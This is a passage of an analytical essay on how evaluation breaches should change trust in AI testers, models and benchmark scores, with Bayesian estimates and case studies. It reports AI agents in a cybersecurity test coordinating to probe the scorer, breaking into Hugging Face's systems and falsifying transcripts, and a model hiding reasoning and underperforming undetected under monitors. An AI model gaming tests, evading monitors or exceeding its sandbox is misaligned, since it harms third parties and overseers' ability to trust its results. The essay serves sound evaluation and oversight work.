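The first premise is weak for accidents that happen to careful and careless testers alike. The third holds only for results that depend on the same trait. Honest marketing and careful network configuration, for example, are different traits, and a company may have either without the other.

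### How much one breach should lower trust

Suppose 5% of sources are unreliable, and people find a breach at 50% of the unreliable sources and 5% of the reliable ones. Among 2,000 sources, 100 are unreliable, and 50 of those have a known breach. Of the 1,900 reliable sources, 95 have one. So the probability that a source with a known breach is unreliable is 50/145, or about 34%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

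odds after the breach = odds before × (chance of the breach at an unreliable source / chance at a reliable one)

Here the odds are 1/19 × 10 = 10/19, which is again a probability of 34%. The inputs are illustrative, and there seem to be no good measurements of them for AI evaluators. The ratio in the brackets matters most, and it changes with what else people know about the breach.

Suppose reliable sources report 80% of their known breaches themselves and unreliable ones report 20%, with outsiders discovering the rest. Suppose also that a common kind of accident happens at 20% of reliable sources and 30% of unreliable ones.

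| What people learn | Chance at an unreliable source | Chance at a reliable source | Probability that the source is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a breach | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| The source reported the breach itself | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Outsiders discovered the breach | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| There was a common accident | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| The source reported a common accident itself | 6% | 16% | 2% |

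In the last row, the probability falls below the original 5%, because with these inputs a reported accident is more typical of reliable sources.

A source's results can still be useful when there is a 34% chance that the source is unreliable. If reliable sources get 95% of their results right and unreliable ones 60%, then confidence in any other result from this source falls from about 93% to 83%. That drop could matter a lot for a safety decision but very little for a choice between two coding agents.

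A second, independent breach would raise the probability of unreliability from 34% to 84%. Two breaches with one cause should count only once.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard run by LMArena. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena tightened its rules. The released version was ranked later and placed about 32nd.

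The votes were genuine, and the score was accurate for the model tested, but Meta released a different model. This casts doubt on the other Llama 4 scores that Meta produced itself, since readers had to take Meta's word for which version it had used. Scores that outsiders obtained by downloading the released model aren't open to this doubt.

Meta chose to submit a special version, so the "common accident" rows of the table don't apply. Its partial disclosure counts somewhat in its favour. The doubt was also fairly easy to resolve, because anyone with enough computing power could run the public version on the same benchmarks. A similar substitution would be much more worrying in a model that only its developer can run.

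### A tester shared by several developers

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, after searching 141,006 runs, all involved test environments run by Irregular. Meta and Google reportedly had misconfigured tests with the firm that year too. If Irregular's work were generally unreliable, that would weaken claims about several competing companies' models.

In a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Axios explains that the models had not "escaped" from the environment, which was already connected to the internet. That shifts most of the blame from the models to the testers.

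It is harder to divide the blame between the two companies. Anthropic says that neither noticed the open connection before its review, and that both could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular had also chosen the fictional company name that matched a real company's web address. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in line with the practice of blameless reviews. That practice encourages staff to report mistakes, but it also makes it hard to tell from the published account who made them.

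If the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from one faulty setup, they count as one breach that affected three companies. Three separate mistakes would be much stronger evidence against Irregular.

Irregular also tests OpenAI's models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios, rose from 27% to 59%. The Anthropic incidents are not direct evidence of a fault in these tests, but keeping the environment sealed matters here too.

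Irregular's FrontierCyber results seem safer. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the test as using real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. During the test, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An agent can't look up a vulnerability that nobody has published, and the product's maker can confirm the discovery without trusting Irregular. The overall score is less protected than these discoveries, because an agent can solve some of the challenges with known vulnerabilities.

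The reported improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra could be smaller than the real one. If Irregular tested the older model with an open connection and the newer one without, only the older model's score would be inflated.

It therefore seems reasonable to trust Irregular's other results slightly less and to ask for network logs showing whether agents reached the internet. Rejecting all of its work would go well beyond the evidence.

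### The medicines tested by Synapse Labs

European regulators went much further with Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, India. Synapse ran bioequivalence studies, which check that a generic medicine delivers as much of its active ingredient as the original. Inspectors found irregularities in its study data and shortcomings in its documents and data-management computer systems. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that the agency then reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for EU companies.

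EMA recommended suspending most of the affected medicines in December 2023 and confirmed this in March 2024. EMA's *Synapse* says there was no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective. EMA recommended suspension because the studies could no longer show that the medicines were equivalent to the originals. In Pollock's terms, the inspection undercut the evidence for equivalence but did not rebut the claim that the medicines were equivalent.

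EMA did not need to find an error in each study, because the inspectors doubted the systems that managed the data from all of them. It reasoned similarly about another Indian laboratory. EMA's *Synchron Research Service* describes irregularities that raised concerns about the company's quality management and the reliability of data from the whole site.

In the Synapse case, a small number of medicines stayed on the market because other data showed they were equivalent, and a re-examination added one more, Nibufar. National authorities could also postpone a suspension for up to two years if a medicine was critical, for example because patients had no alternative. The companies then had one year to submit new data.

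The evidence justified the exception for medicines with other data, because one of their sets of supporting data was intact. Critical medicines had no better evidence than the suspended ones, but they were exempted because suspending them could have done patients more harm.

EMA had a stronger case against Synapse than anyone has published against Irregular, because its inspectors had examined the laboratory's general procedures and found them inadequate, rather than inferring this from a single mishap. A medicine also needs positive evidence to be on the market, while most benchmark scores aren't needed to authorize anything. EMA's approach would suit a model release that depends on one outside tester's finding that a capability is below a threshold. The developer would have to get a replacement finding from another tester, with extra time if withdrawing the model would be harmful.

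An inspection can also restore trust. Suppose that 20% of an unreliable source's evaluations have a serious fault, compared with 2% of a reliable source's. If auditors check ten of the suspect source's other evaluations at random and find no faults, the probability that it is unreliable falls from 34% to about 6%. If they find two faulty ones, it rises to about 91%. Ten audits take much less work than repeating all the source's work, but they are only informative if the auditors choose the evaluations and can recognise the fault.

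### The Hugging Face incident

A model under test is also a source, because evaluators rely on what it does and writes. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

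The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored them, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI, however, describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The motive affects how much to distrust the agents' results on other tests. Stolen answers to ExploitGym are of little use elsewhere, but an agent that tries to find out how a scorer can be fooled may do so wherever it is tested.

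The test helped to provoke this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. However, OpenAI also found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the main model's training runs. This suggests a more general tendency, so the agents may also cheat when they could succeed honestly, which would make their scores on ordinary tests unreliable too.

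According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents involved had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task, but they kept looking for something better because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. A pass by an agent with access to the shared messages is therefore poor evidence of skill, whether or not that agent attacked Hugging Face.

The incident also weakened the agents' logs as evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. That figure is uncertain because the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, though the two findings may refer to different records. Either way, a transcript can show whether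 an agent used a leaked answer only if the agent couldn't edit it.

#### What OpenAI did with the test and its scores

By 20 July, OpenAI had stopped the active ExploitGym runs. It then blocked the test from running and removed it from its index of evaluations. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI had never intended to release that model.

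In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Astra and Sol both ran without the benchmark's six-hour limit. It is unclear whether any runs from July contributed to the 30.3%, and a note on this would have been useful.

Results on other benchmarks may need checking too. During the attack, agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and tampered with a stored copy of one of its environments. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the altered copy. Later CyberGym results are still in doubt if the model being tested could have obtained the private files, even if the tester is trustworthy.

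The claim that Astra is better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol does not depend on ExploitGym alone. OpenAI also built a test from 20 vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026, because it was concerned that exposure to older ones might have affected the benchmark results. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. OpenAI ran both tests, so doubts about it as a tester apply to both, but Irregular's results also support the claim.

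If OpenAI and Irregular each had an independent 34% chance of being unreliable, there would be about a 12% chance that both were unreliable. But they tested the same two models, and a second tester doesn't help if a model cheats in both tests.

#### How much the incident counts against OpenAI

The agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the breach could have happened to a careful tester. OpenAI's response to earlier warnings is stronger evidence about its competence. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but decided the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that someone had taken over an internal service, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

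These failures lower trust in OpenAI's ability to contain and monitor agents, which matters for any result that assumes an agent had no outside help. They give much less reason to doubt, for example, a mathematics score whose proofs outsiders can check.

### Can later tests restore trust in a model?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would do something similar. It planted a tempting shortcut in the test software around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, outside the target the agent was supposed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

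This is good evidence that Astra behaves differently from GPT-5.6 Sol in this test. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on tasks that imitate the test, although its training penalises cheating in general. OpenAI also warns that a zero on this test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

A model may have learned to avoid detection, which would be more troubling. In June, before the incident, METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to hide them. If a reformed model and a model that recognises such tests would both always pass, a pass doesn't help distinguish them.

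The system card offers some evidence for this concern. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors judge the written reasoning, so some of this decrease could come from better concealment. The remaining flags are mildly reassuring because they show that the monitors still catch something.

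Evidence might still restore trust in a model. METR thinks that determining whether a model can be trusted requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that ordinary tests before release aren't enough. Records of what the model did when nothing indicated that it was being tested would be particularly useful, especially if they don't depend on what it wrote about itself.

### When a model debugs its own tests

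Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence how its abilities are measured. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model.

That reason is somewhat circular, because some of the tests that found no such evidence may have used infrastructure the model had debugged. Anthropic also argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, an argument that doesn't depend on the tests in the same way.

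If somebody later found Opus 4.6 to be untrustworthy, that would not invalidate all of its results, because they depend on the model in different ways.

| Result | Depends on the test code Opus 4.6 worked on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI and Finance Agent scores from outside testers | No | Stand as lower limits on ability |
| Anthropic's own capability scores | Possibly | Doubtful until somebody checks the code and regrades the runs |
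| Behaviour tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | No | Doubtful, because the model may have behaved well only in tests |
| Anthropic's own behaviour tests | Possibly | Doubtful for both reasons |
| Anthropic's tests of later models | Possibly | Doubtful if the model's changes are still in the code |

The outside scores are only lower limits because an untrustworthy model might have underperformed on purpose. They also assume that it did not cheat.

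A breach can also affect later models' results, which are easy to overlook. If Anthropic kept code that Opus 4.6 had written and used it to test a successor, the successor's results would be open to doubt even if the successor were honest. A record of which model made each change to the code would let investigators find those results.

#### Would independent code review save the results?

Independent reviewers could save many of the capability scores by confirming that the graders worked correctly, or by repairing them and regrading the stored answers. The model's earlier involvement in the code would then no longer matter. The reviewers would need to understand every relevant change, but Anthropic warns that teams under time pressure may accept code they don't fully understand. Using another copy of the same model as a reviewer would also add little independence.

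Reviewers who check the model's changes could still miss a biased choice of which bugs to fix. Suppose the test code contains 20 bugs, and ten raise the model's score by half a point each while the other ten lower it by the same amount, so they cancel out. If the model fixes only the ten that lower its score, the score ends up 5 points too high, even though every fix is correct. To detect this, reviewers would have to search for the bugs the model didn't fix.

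The fault may also lie outside the code under review. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how somebody could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a running program, to insert a back door into other software. The altered compiler would also insert the same trick into new versions of itself, so nobody would find it by reading the source code of the compiler or the other software. David A. Wheeler later proposed a check that uses a second, independent compiler and compares the results.

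For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a second harness and grader, written without the model's help and run on the same tasks. If the two versions agree, hidden tampering in one of them is much less likely to explain the score. This checks more than a review does because it also tests configuration files and dependencies that the reviewers may not have read.

Neither method would save the behaviour tests, because perfect code would only record accurately that the model behaved well while it was being tested.

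### Does this punish disclosure?

The strongest practical objection to distrusting a source after one breach is that it punishes honesty. Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found, while a tester that never searched has nothing to report, so its record looks clean. If people shift their trust to that tester, others will learn not to search their own logs.

The absence of a reported breach is only weak evidence that a source is reliable. With the original inputs, it lowers the probability that the source is unreliable from 5% to 2.7%, but only if people have looked for breaches as carefully as the inputs assume. If nobody has looked, the probability stays at 5%.

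Disclosure can also count in a source's favour, especially when the source could have kept quiet. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search for break-ins, but Anthropic still deserves considerable credit for reporting them, because the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. OpenAI deserves less credit for its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), because Hugging Face had published news of the attack five days earlier and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

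The objection still has some force. In the earlier table, a self-reported breach raises the probability that a source is unreliable from 5% to 12%, so an honest source can lose trust by reporting one. Ignoring the evidence for that reason would be a mistake. It would also be self-defeating, because if people trusted every source that disclosed a fault, unreliable sources could gain trust by disclosing minor ones.

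A better solution is to decide whether to believe the results separately from how to penalise their source. American aviation partly does this. If a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential safety system, the regulator will usually waive the penalty, but it can still find that the violation occurred. AI developers could similarly agree to keep working with a tester that reports a fault and cooperates with an audit, while treating the results the fault may have affected as doubtful in the meantime.

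Fear of discouraging disclosure can also affect investigators. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free API credits. Investigators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to future incidents have a reason to soften their findings, so it helps that Wijk and colleagues disclosed the conflict.

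## Rescoring, rerunning, annotating and withdrawing results

Once someone discloses a fault, the publisher of the affected results has to choose whether to grade the stored answers again (rescoring), run the model again on a repaired test (rerunning), keep the results and add a note (annotating), or withdraw them.

The choice depends mostly on when the fault took effect. A correct grader can still score a stored record if the fault came after the agent had finished, but not if the fault changed what the agent did.

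In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repairs the 28 faulty tasks. One task required a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for output from a different one, Spark SQL. An agent that followed the instructions might pass if somebody regraded its stored answer. But eight tasks allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. If an agent ran out of resources, the record of its run stops there, and only a new run can show whether it would have succeeded. In the new runs, agents solved some tasks that none had solved before.

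| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore | Stored answers or trajectories, and a sound grader | Careful checking, but little computing | The new grader misreads old files, or the fault had changed the agent's behaviour |
| Rerun | A repaired test and the same model version | Model calls and staff time | Chance changes the verdict, or the model has changed |
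| Annotate | A list of the affected results | Very little | Readers miss the note or can't tell how far the number moved |
| Withdraw | A list of the affected results | The evidence in any sound runs | Sound results disappear, while copies of bad ones remain |

### What a rerun costs

Rerunning an evaluation often costs less than one might expect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, reports that 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In March 2026, *TAU-bench Airline*, HAL's page for the airline benchmark, listed 26 results costing a total of about $1,250. That total is an overestimate because HAL had counted some costs twice.

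The model is harder to replace. Developers retire old versions, and a version can change without warning. On the day DeepSeek released an update to its R1 model in 2025, the hosting company Together AI began serving the update under the old name. Anyone who reran "DeepSeek R1" there afterward tested a different model.

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor proposed rerunning models only on the tasks that had changed. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, that would mean 28 tasks instead of 89. A reader who maintains benchmarks replied that old models are often no longer available and that running complex agent benchmarks is slow. The reader added that a benchmark loses much of its value if it keeps changing, because people use it to compare results over time.

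The objection is strongest for trends. Suppose a 2024 model scored 40% and its 2026 successor 60%, and the repairs would add 10 points to each. If only the successor can still be rerun, the corrected table shows 40% and 70%, so a 20-point gain looks like 30 points. The publisher should leave the older model out of the new table, or use the old scores for both when comparing them. Neither option requires keeping broken tasks in a test of current models.

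A partial rerun must also include the old passes on the repaired tasks, because rerunning only the failures inflates the score. An agent that passes a task half the time will pass 75% of the time if it gets a second attempt after every failure. Anthropic's rerun of 11 flagged BrowseComp passes had a small downward bias.

### Four faults on two leaderboards

Liu found four faults, including the one behind the HAL Generalist's low scores, by rescoring and recalculating results from files that two public leaderboards had released. Liu did this without any new agent runs or model calls.

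One fault was double counting in HAL's cost column. When HAL logs a model call, a wrapper library records it, and the model provider's own library, which the wrapper uses, may record it again with the same reply and token count. HAL's code added up all the records, which doubled the token count in just over half of the runs.

The doubling depended on the scaffold and the provider, so it could distort cost comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, HAL reported correct costs for all ten runs of one scaffold, but most runs of the other two cost about half what it reported. HAL listed one airline result, for Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, at $149.98, when the real cost was $74.99.

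HAL had marked that result and the other 25 on the page as verified, meaning that its team had reproduced them. A second run through the same harness can confirm that a result is repeatable, but it will usually repeat the harness's errors too.

The most consequential fault was that HAL had recorded about half of the Generalist's episodes as failures without running the grader. To grade them, Liu took the agent's actions from the logs, replayed them in a fresh copy of the airline's database and applied the benchmark's rule. Regrading closed the 13-point gap between the Generalist and the Tool-Calling scaffold. It also reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs among the two scaffolds' 27 runs.

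Of the regraded passes, 23 were on tasks that require a database change, and in all 23 the agent had made that change itself.

Liu also tested the replay on episodes that already had a verdict. The replay matched the recorded verdict in 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 84% of the Generalist's. Almost all of the Generalist mismatches were recorded passes that the replay marked as failures, so the corrected Generalist score is more likely to be too low than too high.

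#### The grader's actions in the agent's record

The remaining HAL fault put the grader's actions into the agent's trajectories. The environment adds every action to one list, including the reference solution steps that the grader replays, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records.

The saved lists include the grader's actions, so rescoring from them would be misleading, because it would grade the reference solution along with the agent's work. Liu tried rescoring this way on records whose reference solution has at least two steps. Replaying the lists as saved reproduced the recorded verdict in 70% of cases, and removing the grader's actions first raised that to 92%.

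The grader's actions can be hard to remove because their position in the list varies. They usually come at the end, but when the Generalist had transferred the customer to a human colleague, HAL added the agent's closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle. In a first report in September, Liu looked for them only at the end and so wrongly classed 73 Generalist episodes as ungraded. Liu posted a correction on 2 November.

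### Why a rescore is a new measurement

The second leaderboard is for τ²-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has a command for regrading old trajectories, which should make them comparable with new ones. Liu installed four versions of the software and varied the grading code and the task data separately to see which affected the scores.

Sierra had announced the change to the banking tasks properly, warning in the changelog that scores from before and after release 1.0.1 were not comparable and publishing both sets of results. The new code turned some failures into passes and, in the runs that Liu regraded, no passes into failures. But it raised some scores more than others, which reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions and moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

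The airline tasks changed less visibly. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes fixes to the older tasks that came partly from outside audits, including one by Amazon. Release 1.0.0 includes these fixes, which number more than 75 according to *tau2 bench*, a page in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. Liu found that the release substantially changed the pass criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra listed the fixes in the changelog but did not warn that old and new scores were not comparable.

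When Liu regraded four older airline files under the new criteria, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, or almost 10%. Some changes raised a model's score and others lowered it, so the overall scores moved only between −7 and +2.5 points. Even so, gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-7-sonnet swapped order. Many verdicts can therefore change even when an average changes little, which matters to anyone who uses the results for individual tasks.

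The telecom regrade went wrong because the command failed to recognise a slightly different agent name in four files. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The files come from a mode in which the agent works alone, and replaying them requires the customer's tools as well as the agent's. Without the customer's tools, every replayed call to one returned a "not found" message. The command issued warnings and carried on because release 1.0.1 had made the replay more lenient, to keep old files usable after tools change. A similar file with the expected name kept its score, which shows that the name check was at fault.

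Liu concludes that rescoring is a new measurement, with its own possible errors, and the three regrades support this well. Changing the grading code, the task criteria or the way the environment is rebuilt can change the verdict on the same trajectory. Rescoring is still the easiest way to correct a grading fault, but before using a new grader on old files, it makes sense to regrade some of them with the original code and data. If this doesn't reproduce the old verdicts, something in the replay is wrong, and the new verdicts can't be trusted.

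The study has one author, Liu, and covers only two leaderboards. Both had released their trajectories, which made the audit possible, so the findings don't show how common such faults are on leaderboards that release less. Liu expects to find more because other evaluations have similar designs. This is plausible, but the study didn't survey those evaluations. The scripts are public, and HAL's maintainers reproduced the three HAL faults themselves. Sierra had not replied to the τ²-bench report by 3 November.

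### What the maintainers did

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers added notices dated 5 October and replied two days later that they had confirmed all three faults. Responding within five weeks is fast, especially for a project whose code repository had been closed to changes since July. But by 3 November the maintainers had not changed the archived numbers or trajectories.

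The notices differ in how much they help. HAL now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. This is correct, because HAL had recorded every ungraded episode as a failure, so grading those episodes cannot lower the score. The Generalist's published accuracy on the tasks that use the database was 0.30, but if about 49% of those episodes were ungraded, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79. Liu's rescoring gives an estimate of about 0.43.

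The cost notice is less useful to anyone comparing agents. It says that the overstatement varies between rows and that HAL has not recalculated the costs. If one agent is listed at $100 and another at $60, a reader can't tell which is cheaper, because the first may have cost only $50. HAL could correct the costs from its own logs without rerunning anything.

HAL had withdrawn results over an earlier fault. On 8 December 2025 it removed the Few-Shot scaffold's results, which had cost about $1,000 to produce, because the scaffold's prompt contained tasks from the test. HAL left a dated explanation on the page that pointed to the technical details.

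Withdrawal was the right remedy there. The grader had worked, so rescoring changed nothing, as Liu confirmed on the archived files. Subtracting a fixed amount for the leak would not have worked either, because on the tasks that use the database, Few-Shot scored higher than Tool-Calling with GPT-4.1 (0.51 against 0.29) but lower with DeepSeek V3 (0.22 against 0.38). A rerun with clean examples would have tested a different prompt. HAL kept the withdrawn trajectories available, which is good practice because it let Liu check them later.

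Dropping bad tasks is a form of partial withdrawal. HAL's agent reliability site now has two pages for the airline benchmark. *τ-bench (airline, original)* keeps the results on all 50 tasks, with a warning that 24 of them have known problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26, with every measure recalculated, and HAL uses it for the main results. This keeps the old numbers available without recommending them. However, results from fewer tasks are less precise. For an agent that passes half of its tasks, the standard error rises from about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks to about 10 with 26.

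### Repairs that add a fault

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe a repair that made things worse. They were checking five safety benchmarks with two small open models. Their method was to edit the questions in two ways. Some edits changed only the format or wording, so the score should have stayed about the same. Others changed what the question was about, so on most of the benchmarks the score should have moved. They then divided the second effect by the first:

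ratio = change after edits to the content / max(change after edits to format, change after edits to wording, 0.01)

A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds to content more than to presentation. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

The first fault was that some edits never reached the models. Li and colleagues corrected the code that prepared the questions, but the models received questions built by a separate scoring file, which still left out these edits. A check on the corrected code found that at most 1.8% of the edits had no effect, but in the questions the models received, one type of edit had no effect in 100% of cases on two of the benchmarks.

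During this work they also changed the scoring of ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises toxic statements. The new code took the model's 50 most likely next tokens and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Usually neither answer was among the 50, so the code gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, edits to format and wording appeared to make no difference. Edits to content changed the score by 0.2, but only because they changed the correct answer while the default answer stayed the same.

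The formula gives these values a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20, which looks like an excellent result for the benchmark. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only because they looked at the underlying probabilities. Their final procedure also withholds the ratio unless edits to format or wording move the score by at least 0.02, so it would have withheld this one.

Anyone who repairs a benchmark can make the same mistake, and a cleaner-looking result is poor evidence that the repair worked. Li and colleagues recommend checking the raw scores and running a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. They also want auditors to publish a history of every fault they found, including how it looked in the numbers, whether a repair had introduced it, how far the main result moved, and whether the fault remains. Readers need the before-and-after figures most, because without them they cannot judge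 whether to re-examine an old conclusion.

#### Labels in place of one verdict

Li and colleagues gave each of their ten combinations of model and benchmark a label, instead of declaring it valid or invalid.

| Label | Meaning | What to do next | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | The method doesn't suit this benchmark | Change the question or the method | 3 |
| Scorer unvalidated | The numbers pass, but nobody has checked the scorer | Validate the scorer | 3 |
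| Failed a numerical check | For example, the model barely beat guessing | Gather better evidence | 2 |
| Exploratory | Passed every check in use so far | Publish as provisional | 2 |
| Confirmatory | Passed all six planned checks | Rely on it, within its limits | 0 |

No combination could have reached the last row, because two of the six checks were still only proposals, so the zero there is not evidence against the benchmarks. The scheme has been tried only once, by its inventors, on 200 items per benchmark.

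The idea still seems useful for compromised results. Readers learn very little from "in doubt" about what would resolve the doubt, and a single label for a whole result can hide which parts are still sound. The same HAL entry may have a sound accuracy and a doubled cost. If each number had its own label, such as "not yet checked", "rescored" or "rerun", readers could keep using the accuracy. Li and colleagues choose the main label by a fixed order of priority and list other problems beside it, so readers can still see a second fault.

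### Who has to tell the readers?

A correction helps only if it reaches people who relied on the old result. AI evaluation has no general rule about who must tell them, but financial auditing does. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 2905* applies when an auditor signs a report and later learns of facts that might have changed it.

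The auditor has no duty to keep searching after the report is out. But if new information that would have deserved investigation during the audit appears, the auditor must find out as soon as practicable whether it is reliable and whether the facts existed at the time. The auditor must then act if the facts would have affected the report and if people who are relying on it, or are likely to, would consider them important.

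The audited company has the first duty to tell those people. If it can establish the effect quickly, it issues corrected accounts and explains why. If the investigation will take a long time, the company tells them not to rely on the old accounts and says that corrected ones will follow. The auditor must check that the company has done this. If the company refuses, the auditor informs its directors, then the regulators and everyone known to be relying on the report.

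A separate standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, covers an auditor who discovers that the audit left out a necessary step but has no sign that the accounts are wrong. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that never checked whether its agents could reach the internet. The laboratory should do the missing check, and should tell readers if there is evidence that agents looked up answers.

The maintainers of an AI benchmark know who submitted results, so they are in the best position to notify those companies and researchers. Developers should then tell the readers of their own system cards and safety reports, and the publisher of an index should tell its users. Notices then follow the dependency graph, so nobody has to find every reader alone. An outsider who finds a fault should go to the maintainers first, as Liu did, and publish if they don't respond.

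This duty should be kept small for maintainers, many of whom are academics or volunteers with no contract with the people who quote their scores. Auditors, by contrast, are paid by their clients and can face legal consequences. The auditor's two conditions help limit the duty. Maintainers can note a fault that moves a score by 0.1 points in a changelog, but they should tell everyone who submitted a result about a gap as large as HAL's 13 points. AS 2905 also generally requires corrections only to the most recent accounts, and developers could similarly start with results that still support a current claim.

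It may be hard to know which results people rely on. A new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, effective from 15 December 2026, presumes that people rely on an auditor's report if it is in the company's latest filing of the kind that must contain one. The presumption doesn't apply if circumstances make reliance impossible or unreasonable. The equivalent for AI would be to presume that people rely on any score in the system card of a model that is still on sale.

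Two more details of AS 2905 would also work well for benchmarks. When the effect of a fault is unknown, readers get a prompt warning first and the corrected number later, so they don't have to wait for a rerun to learn of the problem. An auditor who has to make the disclosure should also stick to the facts and avoid commenting on anyone's conduct or motives. A benchmark maintainer can likewise announce that a score is unreliable before anyone knows whether a leak was deliberate.

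### Why notices miss copied numbers

Even a prompt, accurate notice will not reach everyone who used the results. HAL's notices are on its web pages, but a researcher who downloaded the trajectories in August has no reason to return to them, and a paper that quoted the 13-point gap still contains it. SPEC attached its notices to the individual results, which helps anyone who looks up the record but not someone working from an old spreadsheet.

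The underlying problem is that people who copy a score know where it came from, but the maintainers don't know who copied it. Auditors have the same difficulty with shareholders, whose names they usually don't know, so AS 2905 relies on regulators and stock exchanges to pass the warning on. Benchmark scores have no such central channel. Liu suggests putting a list of known errors inside the data archive, which would help people who download it in the future but not those who already have it.

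Copies also lose the details a reader needs to apply a correction. "TAU-bench Airline" can now mean the original 50 tasks or the 26 clean ones, and τ²-bench has its own airline test in two versions with different pass criteria. EvalScope still installs version 0.2.0 for its τ²-bench test and offers version 1.0.0 as a separate benchmark called τ³-bench. Someone who finds an airline score of 56% in a table with no version number can't tell whether a particular notice applies to it. On its own leaderboard, Sierra puts results from release 2.0.0 on a separate tab from older ones and warns readers not to compare them.

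A notice cannot undo every use of flawed evaluation data. The HAL trajectories contain the grader's correct solutions, labelled as the agent's actions. If a developer has already trained a model on those files, the model has learned from the benchmark's answers. This new contamination could affect its later scores on the airline tasks, and correcting the files now would not change the model.

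## Designing evaluations so that one breach spoils less

Developers can't easily make a trained model forget leaked answers, and no notice of a breach reaches everyone who copied a score. Both problems are easier to limit before a breach than after. Evaluators can design their tests so that fewer results depend on any one part, faults are found sooner, and affected results can later be traced and corrected.

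### Sharing a harness

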